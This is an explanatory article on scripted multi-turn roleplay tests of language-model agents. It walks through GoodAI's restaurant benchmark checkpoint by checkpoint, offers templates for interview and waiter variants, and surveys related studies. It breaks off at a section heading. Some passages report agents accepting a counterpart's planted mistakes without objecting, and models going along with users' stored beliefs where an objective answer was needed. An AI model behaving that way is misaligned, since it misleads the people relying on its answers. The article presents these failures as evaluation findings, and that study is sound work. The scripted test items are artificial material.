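# Scripted multi-turn roleplay tests of context and instruction tracking in language-model agents

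## What these tests are and what they are meant to show

A scripted multi-turn roleplay test examines a language-model agent, the kind of system behind chat assistants and automated customer service, by holding a short staged conversation with it. The test's builder gives the agent a part to play, such as a customer in a restaurant, and writes the part of the other speaker, or counterpart, here the waiter. Over several exchanges, the builder checks whether the agent remembers what both speakers said earlier, keeps acting as the customer, and objects when the waiter gets something wrong. The restaurant scene comes from the LTM (long-term memory) Benchmark, a set of tests that the company GoodAI released in 2024.

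### Basic terms

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in some text, adds roughly one word, and repeats the step until the answer is complete, as *Introducing GoodAI LTM Benchmark* (Castillo, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) explains. It reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. An agent is a language model together with the software around it, including any tools or memory. Anyone who tests an agent tests the model and that software together, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A turn is one message to the agent plus the agent's reply.

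The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Among the models GoodAI tested in 2024, it ranged from 8,000 tokens to a million. When a conversation exceeds the window, the model loses access to the oldest text. A model can also fail to use text that still fits, so a large window does not guarantee a good memory.

An external memory stores information outside the context window, such as in a searchable database of past messages or in notes that the agent keeps up to date. The software looks up what seems relevant and copies it back into the window. With such a memory, GoodAI's own agents could handle conversations many times longer than their windows of 16,000 tokens or fewer.

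A system instruction is text that the developer places before the conversation to tell the model its task, its tools or its character. This text can change the result of a test. Anthropic found that system instructions about safety improved how its model Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests, both in single prompts and over several turns. A score therefore applies only to the model with the instruction used in the test, and a builder who changes the instruction needs to test the agent again.

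### Why a single prompt is not enough

The simplest evaluation consists of one prompt, one answer and a rule for grading it. The agent gets everything it needs at once, in its final form. Instructions don't change partway through, and the agent has no earlier replies of its own to account for. This is still true when the prompt is longer. Castillo and colleagues compared the usual memory benchmarks to handing someone a notebook full of information and asking them to find the answer in it.

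Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the difference directly in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took existing tasks of six kinds, including programming and school mathematics, and split each instruction into pieces. In one task, the model must work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the conversational version, the user first asks only how long the boy will need, then supplies the numbers over later turns, at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, the average score fell from 90% with the whole instruction at once to 65% with the pieces. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a solution too early and then rely on it after new facts had made it wrong. A single-prompt test cannot reveal this last problem, because the model has no earlier answer to rely on.

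Those models dated from early 2025. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (*Found in Conversation*, 2026) reported that even frontier models still showed the gap, but they also trained small open models to reach 92–100% of their single-prompt performance in conversation. Training can evidently shrink the gap, which is a reason to measure it again for each model.

More recent evidence also shows that the turns themselves are not always the cause of failure. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 490 simulated conversations, took cases that models consistently failed and put all the user's facts and the final request into one prompt. Models then passed 81% of the cases that required keeping track of changing constraints, but fewer than 2% of those that required questioning a plan the conversation had made obsolete. A single-prompt test would therefore have missed most of the constraint-tracking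 failures, while the obsolete-plan cases were hard in either format.

*ToolTurns* (2026) provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Opening requests scored 2 to 16 points higher than second follow-ups that depended on the dialogue. But the judge did not see the tool results from earlier parts of the conversation, which may have made some correct follow-ups look unsupported, so the size of the real effect is unclear.

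Splitting a question across several messages lowers some models' scores more than others', which matters to anyone choosing between agents. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of question answering with and without document search, Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points above a Gemma model when each question came whole, but the two scored about the same when the questions came in pieces. A ranking from single prompts would have favoured Llama for an advantage that users who asked their questions in pieces would not have seen.

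A test with several turns is not necessarily a good one. Laban and colleagues objected that many multi-turn benchmarks are "episodic", meaning that each turn sets a small task that can be graded on its own. Such tests overestimate how well models converse. A useful roleplay test makes a later turn depend on an earlier one, so that an agent that has lost track of the conversation gives a visibly wrong reply.

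### Three abilities

Memory of earlier turns means recalling what either speaker said and using the current version if details have changed. Role adherence means acting and speaking as the assigned character, within that character's limits, for the whole conversation. For example, an agent playing a restaurant customer should not write the waiter's lines or claim to see into the kitchen. Noticing errors means detecting and pointing out errors that the builder planted on purpose, where the counterpart says or does something that conflicts with the situation so far.

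An agent can remember what it said and still fail to correct someone who misstates it. In an invented example, an agent plays a guest arriving at a hotel, and the receptionist's lines are scripted. The receptionist asks how long the guest is staying, and the agent says two nights. The receptionist then hands over a key and says, "Five nights, just as you asked." The agent says thank you and asks where the lift is. When the receptionist asks how many nights the guest had requested, for the breakfast list, the agent says two.

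The agent spoke as a guest throughout, so it kept its role. Its last answer shows that it still had the number, but it accepted a booking for five nights without objecting. It may have noticed the discrepancy and kept quiet to be polite, but a transcript contains only what the agent wrote, and on that evidence it failed the third check.

The breakfast question lets the builder tell forgetfulness from inattention. Without it, the two would look the same, because an agent that has forgotten the two nights has nothing to compare the five with and will also say thank you. Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction when scoring *AMemGym*, a benchmark for the memory of personal assistants. They ask the assistant directly for each relevant fact about the user. If it knows them all and still gives advice that does not fit, they record a failure to use the information. If it lacks a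 fact, they check whether it never stored the fact or stored it and could not retrieve it.

A model can fail at role adherence even when its memory works. GoodAI's *LTM Benchmark* (2024), a progress report on the second version of the tests, describes Claude 3 Opus starting a separate shopping-list task while still in character as the restaurant customer. The model had retained the role but did not recognize when it ended.

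Recent results suggest that the three abilities have not improved together. In *TurnFlow*, all nine models passed between 87% and 96% of the conversations that tested plain tracking of changing constraints, but the average pass rate was only about 25% when they had to point out a conflict that had built up gradually. In one such conversation, the owner of a small bakery with two part-time employees adds daily 6 a.m. deliveries, catering packages, a staffed counter in a nearby coffee shop and subscription boxes, then asks for a rollout plan. The right reply is that the bakery cannot do all this. The bakery owner's overreach differs from a waiter's slip, and an agent may be better at catching one than the other, but both require the agent to interrupt a conversation that would run more smoothly if it went along.

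### Static tests, dynamic tests and simulated users

In a static test, the builder fixes every message before the conversation starts. GoodAI's static tests specify the messages, the waits between them, which messages are questions, and the expected answers. In a dynamic test, a program computes the next message from the agent's last reply. GoodAI's introductory example asks the agent whether it likes rainy days and continues differently depending on the answer. The restaurant test has to be dynamic because the waiter can bring the wrong dish only after the agent has ordered.

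A simulated user is a language model instructed to improvise the user's side of a conversation. Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior*, a manual for businesses that build agents, describes a system in which language models write test cases that the developer can edit or add to. Each case has an opening message and a hidden plan that gives the simulated user's goal and its reactions to certain questions. The conversation stops after five turns unless the developer raises the limit. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) gives practical reasons for using simulated users. People who act out the user's part are slow and inconsistent, and a recorded reply such as "that one" makes no sense if the agent asks a different question. Simulated users also make mistakes, such as revealing a fact too early.

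The builder's choice of counterpart can change the verdict. Chen and colleagues took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own live conversation, and replayed the successful model's user messages to the model that had failed. That model then passed 46% of the time. When a model was given a recording from its own earlier run, the verdict changed in fewer than 4% of cases. The user messages in a recording evidently reflect the model that took part in it, which can help or hurt the next model tested.

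Cheng and colleagues found something similar for memory systems. They compared live conversations with transcripts that another model had produced, and the setup that ranked first in live conversation ranked fourth with the transcripts. Most language models without a memory system kept their rank, though. A fixed script is still reasonable when the agent's replies don't affect what comes next, and it is much easier to repeat.

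### Where the form comes from

GoodAI says it aims to build agents that learn from every interaction throughout their lives. By early 2024 its developers had several designs for an agent's memory but no good way to tell which was best. The benchmarks they knew of focused on particular methods or on skills of the model alone, such as mathematical reasoning. They wanted a test that would still work as the technology changed, so they required only that the agent exchange written messages, which means a person can take the test too.

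The first version, in February 2024, wiped the agent's memory between rounds of tests. The second, in March, put everything into one long conversation and simply told the agent to disregard the previous test, which left the agent to sort old information from new. Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompts*, described the mature form. A program plays the user, mixes messages from different tests and adds trivia exercises as padding where needed, an arrangement that lowered scores by itself. The stretch of conversation over which one test spreads its messages is its memory span, and the published runs used spans from 2,000 to 500,000 tokens. There are eleven scenarios:

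- Colours: the user changes favourite colour several times and asks for the current one.
- Name list: the user goes by a series of names and asks for all of them.
- Jokes: the user asks which joke came a stated time ago.
- Locations directions: the agent learns where places in a town lie and gives a route.
- Quotes: the agent must add a quotation to one particular later reply.
- Trigger response: the agent must answer a certain phrase with an agreed one.
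- Sally-Anne: the agent predicts where someone will look for an object, usually after another person has moved it unseen.
- Spy meeting: the agent works out an appointment from three cryptic messages.
- Shopping list: the agent reports the list after additions and removals.
- ChapterBreak: the agent reads several chapters of a story and picks the next one's opening from six.
- Restaurant: the agent plays a customer whose meal goes wrong.

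In the first ten tests, the agent mostly takes in information and later answers a question or follows an instruction. GoodAI added the restaurant test in March to give the agent a more active part and to make the exchange feel more natural than a string of prepared messages. The agent makes its own choices, and the test then uses them to create difficulties for it. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues classify the scenario under handling conflicting information and combining separate pieces of it. Their list of skills does not include role adherence, but the test ends early if the agent steps out of its role, so a low score can reflect a failure to stay in role.

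### Who uses such tests

Developers of memory systems use these tests as GoodAI did, to choose between designs. Product teams use a wider range of conversational tests to decide whether a new version of an agent is ready for customers. Anthropic recommends keeping tests that an agent already passes and running them again after every change, so that a drop in the score shows that something has broken. The same tests help a team decide whether to switch to a newly released model, which Anthropic says can take days with good tests and weeks without them. Google Cloud offers its simulated conversations to businesses whose agents have no real users yet.

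AI laboratories also run multi-turn tests, usually of safety, before they release a model. The results can differ from those of single-prompt tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn tests.

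## The restaurant test, step by step

The waiter in the restaurant test is a short program that works out what the agent has ordered and uses the order in later dialogue. GoodAI built its dynamic tests as Python generator functions, which can pause and later resume at the same point with their stored data intact. The benchmark can therefore interrupt the restaurant test, run other tests in the same conversation, and then continue it without losing the order.

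The first version of the test, in March 2024, also gave points for recalling the menu later in the meal. At that time, tests in the benchmark could carry any number of points, so a few examples of an easy test could count for more than one hard test. Version 3 put every test on a scale from 0 to 1, according to GoodAI's *A Standardization Release*. The restaurant test that Castillo-Bolado and colleagues describe has five checkpoints in its script, each worth 0.2. At each checkpoint, the program decides whether the agent has taken one expected action. The first failure ends the test, and the agent keeps the credit it has already earned.

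### The opening instruction

Before the meal, the tester tells the agent that some messages will come from a waiter and that it should answer those as a customer. The waiter's lines are labeled "Waiter:" so the agent can tell them from the shopping lists and jokes that may arrive in between. The tester also asks the agent to give straight answers and not go off script. The agent only has to agree, and it gets no points for agreeing.

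The instruction contains no warning that the meal will go wrong. An agent that knew a mistake was coming could check every plate, which is an easier task.

A run can go wrong before the waiter appears. In one run with a memory span of 32,000 tokens, Mixtral 8x22B agreed to play the customer and then wrote the whole scene, including the waiter's lines. Without having received a menu, it ordered grilled salmon with roasted vegetables and a glass of white wine.

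### The five checkpoints

| Checkpoint | What the waiter does | Action that passes | What the program stores | Main ability tested | Score after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greets the agent, presents the menu and asks for a drink order | Orders a drink, but no meal yet | The drink | Role adherence | 0.2 |
| 2 | Brings the drink and asks for a meal order | Orders a dish on the menu | The first dish | Memory of the menu | 0.4 |
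| 3 | Apologises that this dish is unavailable and offers something else | Orders a different dish on the menu | The second dish, now the current order | Memory of the menu and of the change | 0.6 |
| 4 | Serves a dish the agent did not order | Points out the mistake | That the agent noticed | Noticing errors | 0.8 |
| 5 | Serves the right dish, offers a free drink and asks what the agent was having | Names the drink from checkpoint 1 | The final result | Memory of the agent's own order | 1.0 |

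The first checkpoint requires very little memory. The greeting, the menu and the question about drinks all arrive in one message, so an agent that simply plays along will pass. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues noticed that many models earned some credit here even when they failed the benchmark's other tests completely. A score of 0.2 is therefore weak evidence that an agent can follow a conversation.

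By the second checkpoint, the menu is at least one message back, and in a long conversation it may be thousands of tokens back. An agent that has lost track of the menu can still guess what was on it. The salmon dish that Mixtral made up closely resembles a real one from the benchmark, grilled salmon with lemon herb butter, roasted vegetables and rice pilaf. A menu with less predictable food would make this checkpoint a better test of memory.

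At the third checkpoint, the kitchen never has the dish the agent chose, so every run includes a change of plan. The conversation now contains two meal orders, and the agent has to treat the second as the current one. The waiter repeats the new order and apologises again. This exchange carries no points, but it gives the agent one more reminder of what should arrive.

The program needs both the menu and the current order to choose a wrong dish for the waiter to bring at the fourth checkpoint. Anyone writing a similar test should also exclude the agent's first choice, here the salmon, because a customer might reasonably be pleased that the kitchen had found some after all. The agent can point out the error in any words, and the waiter then apologises and promises to fix it.

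The free drink gives the waiter a natural reason to ask about the agent's earliest choice. The waiter names the dish but not the drink, since naming the drink would give away the answer.

An agent can also fail a checkpoint for a reason other than a lapse in the main ability listed in the table. In one run with a memory span of 120,000 tokens, the waiter told Claude 3 Opus that the filet mignon was unavailable, and the model replied that it was an AI and could not order or eat food. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues attribute this apparent break in role to the model losing access to information it needed.

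### How the program keeps track of the order

The agent can order in its own words, so the program has to turn a sentence into data. In the published runs, a second language model, GPT-4 turbo, read the conversation and the menu and filled in a form after the agent replied. The form covers only what the agent has newly ordered. It has these fields:

- whether the agent ordered anything;
- for each item, whether it is a drink;
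- a short description of the item;
- its number and exact name on the menu;
- whether it is off the menu, which includes dishes the agent has altered.

Ordinary code can then process the result. If the agent asks for "the calamari", the form contains the full name, Crispy Calamari with Marinara Sauce, which the program can insert into the waiter's next line.

A mistake in the stored order can spoil the rest of the run. Suppose an agent says that the soup sounded tempting but it will have the pie, and the program stores the soup. The program might then serve the pie as its deliberate mistake. The agent would correctly say thank you and fail the fourth checkpoint. GoodAI had this kind of trouble in the first version, when GPT-3.5 sometimes split an agent's reply oddly and produced orders that made no sense.

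### A passing run and a run that ends at 0.6

In an invented example of a passing run, the waiter welcomes the agent and hands over a menu with tomato soup, mushroom pie, trout with lentils and lamb stew. "What would you like to drink while you choose?" the waiter asks. "An apple juice, please," says the agent. This raises its score to 0.2. The waiter brings the juice and asks what the agent would like to eat. The agent orders the trout, and its score rises to 0.4.

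The waiter comes back and says the kitchen has run out of trout. The agent says, "Then I'll have the mushroom pie," and the score rises to 0.6. The waiter replies, "Mushroom pie it is. Sorry again," but later brings a lamb stew and says, "Enjoy your meal." The agent says, "I think this is for another table. I ordered the pie," and the score rises to 0.8. The waiter apologises, returns with the pie, offers a free drink and asks, "What were you having?" The agent answers, "Apple juice," and the run ends with a score of 1.0.

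In a second run with the same menu, the agent orders a cider and then the lamb stew. The kitchen has no stew left, so the agent asks for the tomato soup instead. It has done everything right so far and has a score of 0.6. The waiter then arrives with the trout and says, "Here you are, trout with lentils. Enjoy your meal." The agent replies, "Thank you very much, that looks wonderful!"

The program ends the test there. The waiter never brings the soup or asks about the drink, so the score doesn't measure whether the agent still remembered the cider. The invented reply is similar to a real one from GPT-4o, which ordered chicken parmesan, then thanked the waiter for a vegetarian stir-fry and said it looked delicious.

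### One right action at each step

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues designed the test so that each step has one unambiguous action for the agent to take. The story can't continue otherwise, because the program has only one next line ready. The score also depends on this, because if two sensible customers could answer the waiter differently and only one would pass, the checkpoint would partly measure which kind of customer the agent happened to play.

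The same rule appears in *Scripted Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models* (2025), where Coval, a company that tests conversational agents, adapted the restaurant scene. In Coval's example, an agent told to ask an interviewee questions A and B can ask B first and still follow the instruction, unless the instruction adds "in that order."

The waiter's wording also narrows the choices. "What would you like to drink?" leaves room for fewer kinds of answer than "What can I get you?" Even so, the restaurant test breaks its own rule in several places.

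#### Asking about a dish

When the waiter said the salmon was unavailable, Claude 3 Opus mentioned the scallops and the shrimp scampi and asked which the waiter would recommend. Many real customers would do the same, but the third checkpoint requires an order, and the waiter has no recommendation. The program may also wrongly count the question as an order, which makes the result harder to interpret.

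A builder can prepare one extra line for this case, such as "They're both very good. Which shall I bring you?" The agent then gets another chance at the same checkpoint. This fits the principle in Coval's framework that going off script should either be forbidden or be easy to recover from without distorting the result.

#### Ordering everything at once

The first message contains the whole menu, so an agent may well say, "A lemonade and the calamari, please." Castillo-Bolado and colleagues let the test continue if the agent orders a drink but no meal yet. Read strictly, this rule gives a score of zero to an agent that orders both at once.

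If the agent orders its food early, the program should store both the drink and the dish, award both checkpoints, and go straight to the news that the calamari is unavailable. The builder should still record the early order, because the agent had the menu in front of it when it chose the dish. Withholding the food menu until the drink arrives would prevent early orders, but the agent would then see the menu and order from it in the same turn, so the second checkpoint would no longer test memory.

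#### Stage directions

Claude 3 Opus also described its own behaviour between asterisks, such as looking disappointed, studying the menu again and smiling at the waiter. GoodAI acknowledged after the first version that it had not anticipated this. The opening instruction tells the agent to avoid going off script, but it does not specify whether describing a smile counts.

If the reply also contains a clear spoken order, the simplest policy is to ignore the description. But an agent might respond to the wrong dish by writing only that it frowns and pushes the plate away, and it's unclear whether that counts as telling the waiter about the mistake. Instructing the agent to reply only with spoken words would avoid this problem.

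#### Changing a dish

The order form accepts a shortened dish name but treats an added ingredient as a departure from the menu. One of its examples of a departure is a grilled chicken club with crispy bacon. A restaurant would usually add bacon on request, but an agent that asked for it could fail the second checkpoint. The builder can prevent this by telling the agent at the start to order dishes exactly as they appear on the menu.

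Each restriction added this way makes the agent behave less like an ordinary diner, so when the natural reply is easy to handle, it is usually better to add a line for the waiter than another rule for the customer. An easy way to find the problem places is to have a few people play the customer before any agent does. If someone gives a sensible answer and the program has no suitable reply, the script needs more work.

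### A template for other settings

A builder can move the restaurant test to another setting if they keep its main parts. The agent makes a choice of its own, the program stores it, and the counterpart later gets it wrong. Near the end, the counterpart asks about something from much earlier. The change to the order also matters if the builder is testing whether the agent can replace old information with new.

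Coval built a longer test in which the agent plays a recruiter at a technology company. The agent introduces the company and asks four questions in a fixed order. It must also ask a follow-up question whenever the candidate's answer is longer than 60 words, which happens twice. The candidate then asks about something the agent said earlier about the company. Finally, the agent decides whether the candidate is suitable. The test has nine points, four of them for the ordered questions.

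The 60-word limit is unambiguous because the builder can count the words in advance. The final decision is less clear. The job requires Java, a programming language the candidate is uncomfortable with, and Coval expects the agent to take this into account. But a recruiter might think an otherwise strong candidate could learn it. If the builder wants one right answer, they should state in the opening instruction that the agent must reject anyone who lacks a required skill.

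An interview also reverses who leads the conversation. In the restaurant, the waiter asks most of the questions, but here the agent asks them and the program has to supply the candidate's answers. Because the questions have a fixed order, the program can give its answers in the same order. If the agent skips from the first question to the third, the program will reply with the second answer, which will make no sense.

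The following template uses a smaller interview, for a mechanic's job at a bicycle shop. The opening instruction could read:

> You are interviewing someone for a job as a bicycle mechanic. When a message begins with "Candidate:", reply as the interviewer, using spoken words only. Ask these four questions in this order, one per message: How many years have you repaired bicycles? Have you worked on electric bicycles? Which tools do you own? Why do you want to leave your present job? Do not ask anything else until you have finished the list. If the candidate then asks about a trial shift, choose one of Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday for it.

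| Checkpoint | What the candidate says | Action that passes | What the program stores | Main ability tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Good morning. I'm ready when you are." | Asks the question about years of experience | That the agent has asked question 1 | Role adherence |
| 2 | "Six years, all at the same shop." | Asks about electric bicycles | That the agent has asked question 2 | Memory of the instruction |
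| 3 | "Yes, I repair them most weeks." | Asks about tools | That the agent has asked question 3 | Memory of the instruction |
| 4 | "I have everything except a wheel stand." | Asks about leaving the present job | That the agent has asked question 4 | Memory of the instruction |
| 5 | "The shop is closing. When should I come in for a trial shift?" | Chooses one of the three days | The chosen day | Memory of the instruction |
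| 6 | "Great, I'll see you on" followed by one of the other two days | Corrects the day | That the agent noticed | Noticing errors |
| 7 | "Sorry, my mistake. I need to fill in the form now. How many years of experience did I say I had?" | Says six | The final result | Memory of the conversation |

The candidate's first five lines can stay the same in every run, but the sixth has to depend on the agent's choice, as the waiter's wrong dish does. If the agent offers Wednesday, the program can reply with Tuesday or Thursday.

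The instruction to choose one day prevents another ambiguity, since a considerate interviewer might otherwise offer all three and let the candidate decide, leaving the agent no choice to get wrong. The planted error comes after the four questions, so the agent does not have to choose between correcting the candidate and asking the next question.

The builder should allow ordinary remarks around the expected action. An interviewer who says "Six years, that's impressive" before asking about electric bicycles has still asked the right question. But asking about electric bicycles and tools in one message breaks the instruction, and the program should end the run there.

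With equal credit for all seven checkpoints, an agent can earn four sevenths of the score by working through its list of questions. A builder mainly interested in memory could shorten the list to two questions and add another change, such as the candidate asking to move the trial shift. The program would then update the stored day before the candidate misstates it, and the agent would have to correct the candidate with the new day.

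## Writing checks for memory and changing instructions

A memory check is only useful if an agent that has lost the earlier turns will usually fail it. In the bicycle-shop interview, an agent that has lost the candidate's six years of experience might still guess the number, just as it might guess a dish on the restaurant's menu. If the candidate had seventeen years of experience instead, the number would be much harder to guess.

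The builder can find out whether a check depends on memory by deleting the message that contains the fact and running the rest of the test several times. If the agent often passes anyway, it is getting the answer from somewhere else, such as a hint in the question. The builder can also run the test with the fact placed just before the question. If the agent fails even then, it has some other difficulty, perhaps with the wording, and its failures when the fact appears much earlier are weak evidence about its memory.

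In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) used a similar filter to choose instructions for a benchmark of long conversations. They had small language models answer 100 tasks without the instruction, and kept the instruction only if at least 70% of the answers broke it. The filter would remove "Answer in proper English", because models do that anyway.

The difficulty of a memory check depends largely on how many turns separate a fact from the moment the agent needs it, how often the fact changes, and how many other details of the same kind the agent could confuse with it. Changing only one of these at a time makes a drop in the score easier to explain.

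The examples below reverse the roles in the restaurant test. The agent plays the waiter, and a program plays a customer who has come with Tom, Ana and Leo.

### Plain recall

On arrival, the customer says that Tom can't eat sesame, Ana avoids shellfish and Leo avoids dairy. Eight turns later she asks, "Which of them did I say can't have sesame?" Nothing has changed in between, but the facts about Ana and Leo compete with the one about Tom. Without them, the agent could pass by giving the only name it had heard.

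The agent can also shorten the distance by repeating the fact. If it says "No sesame for Tom, of course" while taking the order, the fact is back in the recent conversation, so the builder should count the distance from the last time either speaker mentioned it.

A direct question identifies the fact the agent needs to recall. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) includes harder checks, in which the last message depends on an earlier fact without mentioning it. In one conversation, a user looking for a restaurant says in passing that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home. The agent fails if any recipe contains nuts.

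An agent that has forgotten the allergy could still pass by suggesting a fruit salad. The builder can make this less likely by choosing a request for which most answers are wrong. For example, the customer could ask the waiter to pick a starter for Tom from a menu where five of the six starters contain sesame. An agent that picks at random then passes one time in six.

The builder also has to decide what to do if the waiter asks whether Tom has any allergies. A careful waiter might double-check, but asking doesn't show that the agent remembers. The customer could reply, "I told you when we came in," and give the agent one more chance to show it.

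### A fact that later changes

The customer says there are four people at the table. A few turns later her aunt joins them, and later she says two of the party have to leave before dessert. She then asks how many desserts they will need if everyone who is staying has one, and the correct answer is three.

Here the agent needs all three messages because each change builds on the previous number. If the customer had said "There will be three of us for dessert," the last message would have been enough. Both kinds of update are useful, but only a change that builds on the previous number tests whether the agent has kept the earlier values.

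An agent can pass some memory checks, such as GoodAI's colours test, by remembering only the last statement and giving the most recent value. This shortcut is harder to use if the script adds a competing fact after the final change. For example, our customer might mention that her neighbour came last week with a party of eight. She could also sometimes ask for an old value, such as how many people there were when they arrived.

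The program that checks the answer can create another shortcut. In the colours test, Castillo-Bolado and colleagues give the point if the reply mentions the expected colour. An agent could pass by listing every colour mentioned so far, unless the program also rejects replies that contain a wrong one.

*MultiChallenge* includes a harder variant in which the user edits a document or schedule several times and then returns to an earlier draft. One user refers to the plan "before we adjusted the workshop's ending time". The agent must identify that draft and copy it correctly before making the next change, so it can't rely on the newest draft alone.

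### A list built up by additions and removals

The customer orders two lemonades, a soup and some olives. Over the next few turns she adds another soup, cancels one lemonade and decides against the olives. When she asks the waiter to read back the order, the right answer is one lemonade and two soups.

Removing the olives completely matters because otherwise an agent could get all the names right by listing every item it had heard. The quantities make guessing even harder. GoodAI's shopping-list test draws on twelve items and changes the list six times, by one to three units at a time. Some removals are indirect, such as "I have bought 2 potatoes", which the agent has to recognise as a reason to take potatoes off the list.

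An agent can make this check much easier by repeating the whole list after every change, because its latest reply then contains nearly everything it needs. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues noticed that agents that did this early on often succeeded in every repetition of the test. Repeating the order is sensible for a waiter, so a builder who wants to know whether the agent gets orders right should allow it. A builder who wants to measure memory over a longer stretch of conversation can tell the agent to acknowledge each change in a word or two.

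### A standing instruction with a trigger

Before the family arrives, the manager tells the waiter, "Whenever someone orders fish, warn them that it comes with the head on." Six turns later, Leo orders the trout. The agent has to remember the instruction and recognise that it now applies, although nobody has said the word "fish" since.

The builder chooses the distance to the first trigger, how many times the trigger occurs and how many other standing instructions are in force. The action should be something the agent would rarely do otherwise. An instruction to ask about allergies is a poor choice because many agents playing a waiter will ask anyway. In one of GoodAI's examples, the agent must answer a sneeze with "Here is a tissue for you", which is a less obvious reply than "Bless you".

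An agent could pass by giving every customer the warning, so the script should also have someone order the stew. If the agent, playing the waiter, says the stew comes with its head on, it has remembered the warning but not when to give it.

GoodAI repeats each trigger three times. After one correct reply, the agent can copy what it did before, so its response to the first trigger is the best evidence that it remembered the instruction. The later triggers are still informative, because agents often responded correctly twice and then missed the third. The trigger's wording should also match the instruction. In one run, the instruction specified "Achooo!" but the later trigger was "Achoo!", and an agent using Claude 3 Opus correctly pointed out the mismatch.

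### An instruction due at a certain reply

The manager says, "In your fourth reply, counting your answer to this message as the first, mention that the kitchen closes at ten." The customer's next three messages are about other things. The builder can vary the number and difficulty of the messages in between, but has to state where the count begins. Otherwise, the agent could reasonably mention the closing time in either its fourth or fifth reply.

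The program should check every reply up to the fourth. If it checked only the fourth, an agent could pass by mentioning the closing time in every reply. In GoodAI's quotes test, the agent has to give a famous quotation in a specified reply, between the second and the eighth. It gets credit only if the quotation appears in that reply and not in any earlier one.

Agents that failed usually produced the quotation one reply early or late. They had remembered the instruction but miscounted, whereas an agent that never produced the quotation may have forgotten it. Recording these outcomes separately is useful even if both score zero.

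A model may know a famous quotation from its training and need to remember only the author. GoodAI first tried invented quotations from invented authors, but these triggered the safeguards of almost every agent. A plain sentence about closing time should avoid both problems.

### Information that should no longer be used

The customer asks the waiter to bring candles with dessert, because it is Ana's birthday, and to split the bill three ways. Later she says, "Ana would hate a fuss. Please forget the candles." The waiter should serve dessert without candles.

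An agent that has forgotten the whole conversation will also bring no candles, so the test must check the bill too. To pass, the agent must leave out the candles and split the bill three ways. In some runs the customer should never cancel the candles, so that an agent that always leaves them out fails. The builder can vary the time between the request and the cancellation, and between the cancellation and dessert.

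Broad instructions to forget are risky. When GoodAI told agents to disregard the previous round of a test, many still gave names from it, either along with the new ones or instead of them. Sometimes an agent instead retrieved the instruction to disregard the old information and concluded that it didn't know the answer to the new question either. An instruction that names exactly what it cancels is easier to interpret.

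Some information remains true but does not belong in the answer. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a list of stored facts about a user, about ten on average, followed by a question. In 200 cases, the list contained details from an unrelated part of the user's life, and these inappropriately affected the median model's answer 53% of the time. Another 200 cases tested whether the model would go along with the user's stored beliefs when the question called for an objective answer, and the median failure rate was about 97%.

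These rates are high partly because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as failed if any one of three replies was bad. The rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often models fail this way in ordinary use.

The most useful part for a test builder is the control group of 100 questions that did require a stored fact. GPT-4o misused unrelated facts in only 13% of cases, but it failed 53% of the control questions. Claude Opus 4.5 misused unrelated facts in 18% of cases and failed 2% of the control questions, so it was much better at telling when a stored fact was needed. A filter that passed on only the memories most similar to the question had the same problem as GPT-4o, but more severely. At its strictest setting, it cut failures with unrelated facts from 50% to zero but raised failures on the control questions from 20% to 97%.

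### When the facts are there and the answer is still wrong

An agent can fail a check without having forgotten anything. In the snowball problem described earlier, the model has all the numbers in its context by the end of the conversation and may still give the wrong answer.

Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 such conversations, using 90 to 120 instructions for each kind of task. Another language model played the user and chose which piece of the instruction to reveal next. The researchers did not warn the model under test that the user's first message might be incomplete.

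A builder can copy several controls from the study. One puts all the pieces into a single message as a list. If the model succeeds with this list but fails in conversation, the rewording needed to split up the instruction did not cause the failure. Another control adds a last message that repeats every piece. In the restaurant version, the customer would repeat the whole order before asking the waiter to read it back. A third control repeats all the earlier pieces at each turn.

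The scores dropped even in two-turn conversations, so distance is an unlikely explanation. Most of the loss was in reliability. A model's best attempts at a task in conversation were only slightly worse than its best attempts with the full instruction, but the gap between its best and worst attempts grew much wider.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) disagreed about the cause. They argue that the models can do the tasks but misread what the user wants. When a request is incomplete, a model fills the gaps with what a typical user would mean, and a user who reveals details gradually may not correct these guesses.

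To test this, they put a second language model between the user and the assistant. This mediator read the conversation and rewrote it as one complete request, following guidelines drawn from five earlier examples per task. They used four of the original six tasks, revealed the pieces of each request in a logical order, and ran each test five times. GPT-5.2 averaged 48.5% when it received the pieces directly and 72.6% with the mediator. Its four task scores with full instructions average about 91%, although the paper reports 92.7%.

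Mem0, a tool that stores facts about the user and retrieves them later, raised GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6% to 56.5%, while the mediator raised it to 73.9%. This is good evidence that recalling the facts was not the main difficulty.

The mediator experiment is weaker evidence for a mismatch of intent, because it doesn't separate the benefit of understanding the user from the benefit of hiding the assistant's earlier replies. One of the mediator's guidelines was to collect the details the user had given and ignore those replies. This removed the assistant's earlier mistakes from its input, and Laban and colleagues had found that relying on such mistakes was part of the problem. Liu and colleagues also claim that better training alone cannot close the gap, which is hard to reconcile with the gains that Chen, Wu and Leskovec achieved by training small models.

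The builder should take the same precautions under either explanation. A check that requires the agent to use several facts together should end with direct questions like those in AMemGym. The last request should also be explicit enough that a person reading the whole conversation would know what to do.

### Instructions that pile up

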